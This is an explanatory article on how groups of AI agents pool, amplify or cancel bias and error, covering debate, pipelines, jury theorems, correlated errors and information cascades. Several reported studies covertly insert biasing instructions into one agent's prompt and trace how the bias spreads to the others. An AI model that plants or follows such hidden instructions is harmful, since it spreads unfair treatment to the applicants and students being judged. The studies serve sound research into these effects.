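# Diversity, shared bias and echo chambers in groups of AI systems

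## How a group of AI systems can be more or less biased than its members

A group of AI agents can be more biased than any of its members, less biased than all of them, or somewhere in between. An agent is a running AI system that gives answers or takes actions with little human supervision. It is usually a language model with a written instruction called a prompt. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes answers, summaries and computer code by repeating that prediction. Developers increasingly put several agents on one task, where they vote on answers, criticise one another's drafts, grade one another's work or pass results down a chain. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as plausible that interactions between agents will come to outnumber interactions among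 people.

Suppose three AI screeners rate a job applicant whose record merits a 7 out of 10. If one generously gives an 8, another harshly gives a 6, and the third gives a 7, the average is right even though two of the three were wrong. But if all three mark the applicant down to a 6, perhaps because they learned from similar text that a career break is a bad sign, the average is also 6, and adding a hundred screeners with the same bias would not change the average.

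So far the screeners have worked alone. Let them work in turn instead. The first gives a 6 and writes that the career break is a worry. The second would also have given a 6, but it now meets the same doubt twice, once in the résumé and once in the first screener's comment, and it gives a 5. The third reads two worried comments and gives a 4. No new fact about the applicant has come in, yet the average has dropped to 5, lower than any screener would have gone alone. (Reading can help too. Had the first screener's comment pointed out that the break was parental leave, the others might have raised their marks.)

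Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran an experiment close to this last version. Four AI evaluators scored invented résumés from 1 to 5 over five rounds, and after each round they saw one another's scores and reasons. For two rounds, the researchers added an instruction to one evaluator's prompt to lean toward stereotypical hiring outcomes, then removed it. The other evaluators picked up the ethnic gap in scores and kept it after the instruction was gone. The experiment shows that a bias can spread through a group, but because the researchers planted this one, it doesn't show how often biases arise unprompted.

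### Panel, debate and pipeline

Most groups of agents use one of three arrangements or a mix of them. In a panel, the agents answer separately and a rule, such as an average or a majority vote, combines their answers. How much this helps depends on error correlation, the degree to which the agents are wrong on the same cases.

In a debate, agents answer, read one another's answers and answer again. The procedure that later work builds on comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, who mostly used three copies of an early ChatGPT model and two rounds. It goes as follows:

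1. Each copy receives the same question and answers it alone, with its reasoning.
2. Each copy then receives the other copies' answers, with an instruction to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
3. Each copy writes a new answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, by which time the copies have nearly always settled on one answer.

In one of their examples, two copies had to count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, which was still wrong, and a round later to 595.

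On arithmetic problems, a single copy of the model was right 67% of the time, a majority vote of three copies 69%, and a debate 82%. On school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but with only a hundred problems, the difference between vote and debate is within the margin of error. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the debate still ended on the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. But Du and colleagues also saw debates end on wrong answers that the copies then confidently affirmed. They described the models as rather "agreeable", and prompts that made the copies hold to their own solutions longer led to better final answers. This agreeableness is a form of conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt an answer because others give it.

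Later tests of debate have had mixed results. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate can lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports consistent gains, which depended most on how accurate the members were at the start.

In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline to predict which students would fail a course. One agent summarised patterns in the data, and a second used that summary to make predictions. When the second agent disagreed with a conventional statistical model, a third agent decided. The researchers then covertly told some or all of the agents to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured the effect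 by adding the fall in the predicted failure rate for women to the rise for men.

With Google's Gemini 3 as the underlying model, biasing the three agents one at a time produced shifts that add up to 0.188, while biasing them together produced a shift of 0.366. Wu and colleagues present this excess over the sum as the general finding in their abstract, but in the three-agent pipeline it holds for only two of the five models they tried. For the other three, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. For all five models, biasing every agent moved the outcome more than biasing any single one, though in some cases by less than the margin of error. Amplification is an increase in measured bias from the first or isolated answers to the group's final output, and these figures show that its size depends on what one compares the group with.

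### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the true value. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) distinguishes this from gender or racial bias. Bias in this second sense is unequal treatment, a systematic lean for or against a group of people. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) describes the first kind as "inaccurate" and the second as "undesirable", and adds that an output can be accurate and still reproduce an unfair social pattern. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), gender bias in the algorithm of Austria's public employment service was more than statistical error, because the algorithm amplified existing discrimination.

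A finding about error need not hold for unequal treatment. For example, a single screener assessing 100 women and 100 men, all qualified for a job, might wrongly reject 10 of each, while a panel wrongly rejects 10 women and 2 men. The panel is more accurate, with 12 errors instead of 20, but its rejection rate is eight percentage points higher for women than for men, whereas the screener's was the same for both. Measuring error also requires a known right answer, while unequal treatment can be tested without one, for example by changing only the name on a résumé and seeing whether the decision changes.

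Whether a group of AI systems looks more or less biased than its members can also depend on how bias is measured. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had one model summarise résumés and another score the candidates, using names that signalled different races and genders. When the judging model was given the résumés directly, some name groups scored higher on average than others. When it was given only the summariser's one-sentence assessment, those average differences almost disappeared. But the share of name pairs that put the same résumé on opposite sides of the hiring threshold rose from 5.6% to 8.8% with one judge and from 2.9% to 10.2% with another. Someone who checked only group averages would have judged the second arrangement fairer. The names don't explain all of this instability, though, because most of the summaries that changed sharply with the name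 also changed when the researchers reran the model without changing the name.

Some measures draw on both meanings. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, asked trios of different models to predict from census-style profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and recorded the gap in accuracy between men and women. Each trio debated in two formats, one in which the agents joined a running discussion and one in which they drafted alone before revising. The three trios they singled out went in three directions:

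| Trio | Gap of each model alone | Gap after debate (two formats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The first trio had a wider gap than any of its members, and the second had a narrower one than any of its members. The third trio's gap was at least as wide as its fairest member's but much narrower than its least fair member's. The test used only 488 profiles, so a shift of two percentage points can come from fewer than ten changed answers, and any single row is weaker evidence than the spread over all the trios. On this task, the median group's gap was about 3% smaller than a member's, but in the worst twentieth of comparisons the group's gap was at least 38% larger.

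### Different models, or one model in several roles

Errors can cancel only if the group's members differ, and the easiest way to get some variation is to run one model several times. For each next word, a language model computes a score $z$ for every candidate and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. The number $T$, called the sampling temperature, controls how random the choice is. When $T$ is near zero, the model nearly always picks the top-scoring candidate. Higher settings give more varied text but also, as *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes, more errors and nonsense. At any given temperature, repeated answers are still draws from the same distribution, as *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out about experiments of this kind. If that distribution leans one way, the average of the answers will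 too.

A role prompt tells the model to answer as, for example, a doctor or a sceptical reviewer, which changes what the model conditions its answer on. This produces real variation in the text, but every role relies on the same training, and *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes the difficulty of keeping such personas distinct as a known limitation. Heterogeneity in the stricter sense means real differences among the members, above all different underlying models.

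It is unclear how much diversity among its members improves a group's performance. Du and colleagues raised a debate's score on exam questions from 71.1% to 74.2% using only role prompts. They also had ChatGPT debate Google's Bard on 20 mathematics problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14 and the pair solved 17. Both trials were tiny. *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) compares a mixed pool of three models with each model playing proponent, opponent and mediator by itself, on 500 questions about images. The single models scored 64.8%, 68.0% and 70.2%, and the mixed pool scored 72.4%. The mixed pool answered only eleven more questions correctly than the best single model, and it also used a different procedure for working together, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

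However, when Ganesh and colleagues repeated their experiments with a different model in each role, the planted hiring bias still spread. Models from different companies can share blind spots. When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, known as monoculture, a panel of models from several companies may be less varied than it looks.

### Whether fairness carries over from the parts to the whole

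Compositionality is the question of whether a property of the parts carries over to the system built from them. If several systems each leak a limited, measured amount of private information about the same people, well-developed mathematics describes how the leaks add up. Researchers know much less about fairness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the way fairness guarantees combine "little-understood" and warns that networks of agents can make unfairness and bias worse.

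Their argument starts from decisions that can't be divided, such as hire or reject. Perfect fairness is then often impossible, so most guarantees allow each system a small amount of unfairness. If several systems decide independently about the same people, those small amounts can fall on the same individuals or groups every time and add up. Hammond and colleagues add that if a few similar models power most agents, the agents will share biases as well. But they also say that systems designed to decide jointly could cancel out one another's unfairness, and sometimes reach a level of fairness that none could reach alone.

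*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) is cited for the claim that networks make bias worse. As in the children's game of telephone, the experimenters asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, then fed each shortened version back with the same request, for three shortenings in all. They ran this five times per story. Details that fitted gender stereotypes survived about six percentage points more often than details that contradicted them. Negative, social and threatening details also survived more often, as they do when people retell stories.

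This is weak support for a claim about networks. The study used one model rather than a group, and most of the change happened at the first step, with the story broadly stable after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that a single summary is enough to produce the effect. They also use "bias" neutrally, to mean any tendency to keep some content over other content. A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues is more directly relevant to chains, though it measured error, not unfairness. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and the share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

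An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views like their own and become more confident in them because they hear them repeated. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a person with two AI assistants, one that picks news articles and one that picks social media posts. Each assistant both adapts to the person's beliefs and shapes them, so together they can entrench a belief faster than either could alone. The same loop can occur in a group made up only of AI agents, when each agent treats the others' agreement as new evidence.

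Varied members might instead correct one another, and some evidence supports this for both meanings of bias. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested how well models match the norms of different cultures, measuring both their accuracy and how evenly it was spread. Debate between models raised average accuracy and slightly narrowed the gap between the English-speaking countries, on which the models did best, and other cultural groups. On a scale where 1 means parity, debates averaged 0.972, compared with 0.964 for a single judge model, and the best pair reached 0.994. The gain in evenness is small, but it is the opposite of the effect Hammond and colleagues fear.

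### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematics can show what follows from an assumption, such as how fast a vote improves if its members err independently, but whether real models err independently has to be measured. Researchers do this by giving many models the same questions and counting how often they make the same mistake. They can learn a good deal from these counts about panels whose members answer separately, but little about what happens once members read one another's answers.

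In experiments on debates and pipelines, a researcher can change one thing, such as a single agent's prompt, and hold the rest fixed. But these experiments are artificial. Researchers often plant the biases, the tasks are short, and several of the best-known results come from 2023 models that developers have since replaced. Hammond and colleagues see the same difficulty in simulating whole networks of agents, where a simulation has to be realistic enough to predict the real system and simple enough to analyse.

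Records from systems in use are not artificial, but several causes usually act at once in them, and the right answer is often missing. For example, an employer does not learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so unequal treatment tends to be easier to find in such records than error.

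## What mathematics says about pooling separate judgments

Most of the mathematics of panels whose members never see one another's answers predates language models and applies equally to jurors or thermometers.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the first result of this kind in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, that a group decides by majority vote. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it makes two assumptions. Every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half. The voters are also right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. It follows that a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and that this probability approaches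 1 as the group grows. (The number of voters is odd throughout, to avoid ties.)

For example, suppose that nine voters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least five of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{9-k}\approx 0.90.$$

Three such voters would be right 78% of the time, and five 84%.

More voters help because two newcomers are more likely to correct a group's wrong decision than to overturn a right one. In a group of $2k+1$, they can change the outcome only if the original majority was a single vote. If only $k$ of the original voters were right, two correct newcomers correct the decision, which happens with probability $\binom{2k+1}{k}p^{k+2}(1-p)^{k+1}$. If $k+1$ were right, two mistaken newcomers overturn it, with probability $\binom{2k+1}{k}p^{k+1}(1-p)^{k+2}$. The first case is therefore $p/(1-p)$ times as likely as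 the second, or more than twice as likely at $p=0.7$.

If the voters are worse than chance, the ratio falls below one and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine independent voters who are each right 30% of the time reach the right answer only 10% of the time, and a very large group of them is almost always wrong.

Adding voters reduces a majority's error faster when each voter is more accurate. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, uses a standard inequality to show that a majority of $n$ voters, each right with probability $p$, is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. By this bound, 87 voters are enough to bring the error below one in a thousand if each is right 70% of the time, but about 1,400 are needed if each is right 55% of the time.

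Majority voting can also widen unequal treatment. Suppose nine screeners independently assess equally qualified applicants, and each accepts 55% of the men and 45% of the women. A majority vote then accepts 62% of the men and 38% of the women, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 24. With enough screeners, the panel would accept nearly all the men and almost none of the women. The vote amplifies the slight bias that the screeners share, even though none of them influences another.

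### Averages

When the answers are numbers, a panel can average them, and an exact identity connects its error to how much the members disagree. Let $t$ be the true value, $g_i$ the guess of member $i$, and $\bar g$ the average of the $n$ guesses. Each member's error has two parts:

$$g_i-t=(\bar g-t)+(g_i-\bar g).$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar g-t)$ times the average of $g_i-\bar g$, which is zero because deviations from an average always cancel. Rearranging what is left gives

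$$(\bar g-t)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(g_i-t)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(g_i-\bar g)^2.$$

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus diversity, which is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this result for groups of small neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and called the diversity term "ambiguity". The social scientist Scott Page later popularised the result as the diversity prediction theorem.

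Suppose the true value is 100:

| Guesses | Average guess | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Group squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 125 | 105 | 241.7 | 216.7 | 25 |
| 110, 120, 145 | 125 | 841.7 | 216.7 | 625 |
| 90, 100, 155 | 115 | 1,041.7 | 816.7 | 225 |

In the first row, some members guess too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancel. The second row adds 20 to every guess, as a shared bias would. The guesses are as far apart as before, so diversity is unchanged, but averaging removes none of the extra 20 and the group's squared error rises from 25 to 625.

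The third row changes only the highest guess, from 125 to 155. Diversity almost quadruples, but the group does worse than in the first row because the average individual error grows by a larger amount. Adding disagreement by making members less accurate therefore helps only if the disagreement gained outweighs the accuracy lost. Krogh and Vedelsby encountered this trade-off when they trained five networks to reproduce a simple wave from 200 examples. Training each network on a different 160 of the examples was meant to make them disagree more, but it also gave each one less to learn from. The group's error was the same as when every network used all 200, and in other set-ups it went up or down.

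Because diversity cannot be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average member's. It can still be larger than the best member's, as in the first row, where one member guessed exactly right.

Anyone can compute a group's diversity without knowing the true value. The members' average squared error is always at least as large as their diversity, so if they disagree widely, some of them must be badly wrong. But close agreement doesn't show that they are right, because, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, members with a strong common bias agree even on new inputs.

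If a panel averages its members' scores, the gap between its average scores for men and women is the average of the members' gaps. If one member favours men by 4 points and the other two favour women by 3 and 1, the panel has no gap. If all three favour men, by 3, 4 and 5 points, the panel favours men by 4. Averaging therefore can't make the gap in scores wider than that of the most biased member, whereas a majority vote can make the gap in acceptance rates wider than any member's.

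### Errors that coincide

Condorcet's assumption of independence is rarely true, and its failure can matter a great deal. Suppose three members answer ten questions and each gets exactly two wrong:

| A is wrong on | B is wrong on | C is wrong on | The majority is wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | none |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Every member scores 80% in every row, but the majority vote scores 100%, 80% and 70% respectively. In the last row, the panel is less accurate than any of its members.

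The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never communicate may still not err independently, because a common cause can lead them to the same error. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and scientists learn the same methods. Language models learn from much of the same text and encounter the same misleading wording in a question, and measurements find that they make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

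The effective number of votes expresses the cost of this overlap. Score each member 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and let $r$ be the correlation between the scores of any two members. Each score has variance $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $r\sigma^2$. The share of members who are right is the sum of the scores divided by $n$, so its variance combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances and divides them by $n^2$:

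$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

For $m$ independent members the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r},$$

and this $m$ is the effective number of votes. At a correlation of 0.3, nine members are worth 2.6 independent ones and a hundred members are worth 3.3. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/r$, so no panel with that correlation is ever worth more than 3.3 votes. Even at a correlation of only 0.1, as Aksu notes, a thousand members are worth about ten.

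### When a larger panel stops improving

The effective number of votes measures how much the share of right votes varies from question to question, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Two panels can have the same individual accuracy and correlation, yet how often their majorities are wrong can change very differently as the panels grow.

In panel A, every member is certain to be right on half the questions and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others. In panel B, every member has a 90% chance on four fifths of the questions and a 40% chance on the remaining fifth. Once the type of question is fixed, the members err independently. In both panels each member is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.25, which caps the effective number of votes at 4. The majority is right this often:

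| Members | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 82% | 85% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% |
| 9 | 87% | 85% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Panel B is slightly more accurate at first, but its accuracy peaks at five members and then falls to that of a single member. Its members are worse than chance on hard questions, so extra votes make a wrong majority more likely. Panel A's members are not worse than chance on any type of question, so correlation only slows the panel's improvement as it grows.

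Aksu proves the general rule for groups whose members err independently once everything they have in common is held fixed. In an unlimited group, the majority is right whenever the shared circumstances give each member a better than even chance of being right, and wrong whenever they give each member a worse than even chance. As members are added, the majority's error rate therefore approaches the probability that the shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. If they never do, the error rate approaches zero.

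The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty as a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence. Independence is plausible only when all the common causes are held fixed, including any misleading evidence. But voters who have all seen the same misleading evidence are probably not competent on that case. The entry gives a revised theorem with a weaker condition. For any distance from one half, an accuracy that far above must occur at least as often as an accuracy that far below. Majorities in larger groups are then still more reliable, though their accuracy usually levels off below 100%. Panel B fails this condition because an accuracy of 40% occurs on a fifth of its questions and an accuracy of 60% never occurs.

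For repeated runs of one language model, the shared circumstance is the question. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among very many runs matches the answer the model gives more than half the time, so the vote is wrong whenever the model leans towards the wrong answer.

To calculate the size of the floor, one has to assume how the shared circumstances vary. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a one-factor model, in which each member $j$ has a hidden score on each question:

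$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j.$$

Here $U$ is the same for all members and can be read as how easy the question is for everyone, while $\xi_j$ is the member's own luck. Both are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members' hidden scores. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A member is wrong when its score falls below $-\Phi^{-1}(p)$, a cut-off that makes each member right with probability $p$. The floor follows in three steps:

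1. Fix the shared factor at $U=u$. The members now err independently, each with probability $\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$.
2. An unlimited majority is wrong when this probability exceeds one half. That happens when the expression inside $\Phi$ is positive, or in other words when $u<-\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}$.
3. The shared factor falls below that value with probability

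$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

For members who are right 80% of the time, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is about 0.84. If $\rho=0.6$, the floor on the group's error is $\Phi(-1.09)$, or about 14%, so even an unlimited number of such members would cut the error only from 20% to 14%. With $\rho=0.2$ the floor would be 3%, and with $\rho=0.9$ it would be 19%. A majority vote is already the best way to combine the votes in this model, because the members are interchangeable and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct.

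The hidden correlation $\rho$ differs from the correlation $r$ in the effective-votes formula, although Aksu uses one symbol for both. For members who are right 80% of the time, a $\rho$ of 0.6 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.37. The one-factor model gives an error floor for every positive $\rho$, because its shared normal variable is occasionally low enough to push every member's accuracy below chance. Panel A shows that correlation alone does not imply such a floor.

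### Choosing members that complement one another

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models erred independently, the best panel of $k$ models would be the $k$ most accurate. In their proof, a weaker model is equivalent to a stronger one with some of its answers flipped at random. For example, randomly flipping a third of the answers of a model that is right 80% of the time makes it right 60% of the time. Random flips can't add information about the truth, so replacing the weaker model with the stronger one never makes the panel worse.

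A panel that gives every vote equal weight can be less accurate than its best member. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time. The best weight for each vote is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the member is right. The strongest member then gets a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, so the two weaker members can't outvote it.

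When models' errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model that errs on different questions may be a better addition to a panel than a stronger one that errs on the same questions. Turkmen and colleagues choose models one at a time, starting with the most accurate and then adding whichever model's answers give the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. They combine the answers with a table instead of a vote. For each pattern of yes and no answers, the table records whether "yes" or "no" was correct more often on past questions. A panel can therefore answer "no" even when most of its members say "yes", if "no" was usually correct for that pattern.

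The researchers tested the method on 4,183 medical exam questions. They turned each question into two yes-or-no items, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer, and gave them to twelve models. They used four fifths of the items to choose the panel and build the table, and the rest for testing. They repeated this over three temperatures, two runs and five random splits. The most accurate model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on 17.1% of the test items. A panel of the five most accurate models was wrong on 17.0%, and a panel of five complementary models on 16.3%. In a representative run, the four most accurate models all came from OpenAI, whereas the complementary panel combined two OpenAI models with models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google.

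On a general-knowledge exam with thirteen models, the best single model was wrong on 15.1% of items, the six most accurate together on 14.9% and six complementary models on 14.1%. The complementary six's improvements over the best single model and over the six most accurate are each about one standard deviation between runs. Part of the improvement over the six most accurate also comes from the table, because those six were wrong on only 14.5% of items with a plain majority vote. When the models labelled film reviews positive or negative, the hidden correlations averaged 0.90 and careful selection made almost no difference. Choosing complementary models therefore seems to help a little, but it requires thousands of questions with known answers.

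Turkmen and colleagues also tried a rule that rewards accuracy but penalises any overlap with the answers of the models already chosen. It worked badly on the medical questions, where it soon picked models that were right only about two thirds of the time. A majority vote among its first five choices was wrong on 22.0% of items, far more often than GPT-5-chat alone.

Adding every model didn't help either. A majority vote among all twelve was wrong on 18.9% of the medical items, a higher error rate than the best single model's. This is close to the 18.6% floor that the one-factor formula predicts from the pool's average accuracy of 74.6% and average hidden correlation of 0.55. The match is only a rough check, since the formula assumes an unlimited number of equally good members and this pool had twelve unequal ones. But the researchers also simulated errors with a fitted one-factor model,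 and the number of AI models wrong at the same time followed nearly the same distribution as in the real data.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make the bolder claim that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. Their claim is about searching for a good solution, which is a different task from voting on an answer.

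In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle and each has a random value between 0 and 100. The problem solvers are simple search programs that look for a high value. Each has an ordered list of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. A program with this list checks the points 1, 4 and 11 steps ahead in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a group, the programs take turns and share only the point they have reached, not opinions. Each starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when none can find a higher value.

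With step sizes up to 20, there are 6,840 possible programs. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten programs with the best individual scores reached an average value of 93.5, while groups of ten chosen at random reached 96.1. With steps only up to 12, the best programs averaged 92.6 and the random ones 94.5. That difference narrowed when the groups were enlarged to twenty, with the best at 93.8 and the random ones at 94.7, partly because the group of the best became more varied.

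Hong and Page also prove a theorem that they sum up as "diversity trumps ability". They assume that no program always finds the best solution, that every solution short of the best can be improved by some program, and that one program has the highest average score. They then draw a large pool of programs at random, with repetition allowed, and compare its top performers with a fresh random draw of the same size. With large enough numbers, the random group beats the top performers.

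Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It can fail when two solutions have equal value, because a program can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the group may never reach the best solution. Ruling out ties repairs the proof, but Thompson shows that the corrected theorem establishes little. If 50 programs are drawn by rolling a die to choose among six, the group will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions guarantee that the six together find the best solution. If 10,000 are drawn instead and the best 50 kept, the group will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best program, which by assumption do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares all the programs with a single program, and does not address choosing some members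 from a pool of distinct candidates.

Hong and Page partly anticipated this criticism. They wrote that the identical copies result from simplifications in the version they published, and that in a more general version the best performers are similar but not necessarily the same. That answers the complaint about exact copies, but not the one that the groups must be very large.

Thompson also argues that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long known, rather than the benefits of diversity. Hong and Page measure diversity by comparing two lists of steps position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

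A simpler explanation is that the random group does better because it covers more step sizes. In the lists of programs that Thompson prints, the ten best programs use only 10 different step sizes between them, and the ten random ones use 19 of the possible 20. A group stops only at a point that beats every point its steps can reach. Counting that point, the best programs therefore stop at the highest of 11 values and the random ones at the highest of 20. For random values between 0 and 100, those maximums average about 92 and 95, close to the group scores that Hong and Page report. Covering more steps is a real kind of diversity, but Hong and Page's measure doesn't capture it, because it treats the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though they contain the same steps.

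Page similarly argues in *Making the Difference* that diversity helps in problem solving because it combines different tools, not because it spreads risk as it does for an investor. After replicating the 2004 models, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

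The simulation has limited implications for a panel of AI models because its programs were close in ability. In a typical run with steps up to 12, the best program scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random sacrificed very little ability. The models in the medical test ranged from 66% to 83% correct, so choosing them for variety alone would sacrifice much more.

The programs can also read off the value of each point, so they always detect an improvement, and one member with the right step is enough to improve the group's solution. When a panel votes without a way to check answers, a correct minority loses. A reliable check would make the panel's task more like the search problem. In an example from Aksu, a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so an answer that starts with a 55% chance of being right has an 83% chance after passing the check. The calculation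 assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that produced the answer. A checker prone to the same mistakes as the model would accept many of its wrong answers.

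## What theory and human experiments say when members influence one another

Once the members of a group see one another's answers, their errors are no longer independent, even if they were at first. An answer can pass on evidence that other members lacked or a mistake. Economists, sociologists and physicists modelled both effects long before language models existed.

### Information cascades

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, consider people who choose in turn between two options, one of which is better. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the better option with probability $p$, where $p$ is greater than one half. Each also sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals. Everyone reasons correctly and wants only to be right, and anyone whose evidence is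 evenly balanced tosses a coin. The choices then go as follows:

1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person can work out the first person's signal from the choice. If the two signals agree, the second person makes the same choice. If they conflict, the second person tosses a coin.
3. If the first two people chose the same option, the third follows them whatever their own signal. The first choice reveals a signal and the second probably does, so together they outweigh a single signal that points the other way.
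4. The third choice therefore reveals nothing, which leaves the fourth person in the same position as the third. Everyone after that copies too. This is an information cascade.
5. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts afresh with the third person.

Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time. The first two signals are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. They conflict with probability 0.42, and in half of those cases the coin makes the second person copy the first, who is equally likely to be the one who was right or the one who was wrong. That adds 0.105 to each side. After two people, the group is in a correct cascade with probability 0.595, in a wrong one with probability 0.195, and in neither with probability 0.21. Since the odds are the same each time the process restarts, the share of cascades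 that settle on the wrong option is

$$\frac{0.195}{0.595+0.195}\approx 0.25.$$

A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others barely helps. A vote among people who chose separately would do far better:

| Signals are right | One person alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | A majority of nine separate voters is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 27% |
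| 70% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |

A longer queue doesn't help either. Even if signals are barely better than chance, the probability that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%, and everyone who arrives after a cascade starts adds no information. The exact figures depend on the assumption that people with balanced evidence flip a coin. If they always followed their own signal instead, the share of cascades that are wrong at $p=0.7$ would fall to 16%, because more of the early choices would reveal people's signals.

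*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing in turn between neighbouring restaurants A and B. Everyone knows beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people have signals in favour of B, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first, so they go to A because of its slight initial advantage. They would have chosen A with either signal, so their choice reveals nothing about the signal they had. The third person is therefore in the same position and does the same, and all hundred end up at A. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have known about two signals for B and chosen B, and so would everybody after that.

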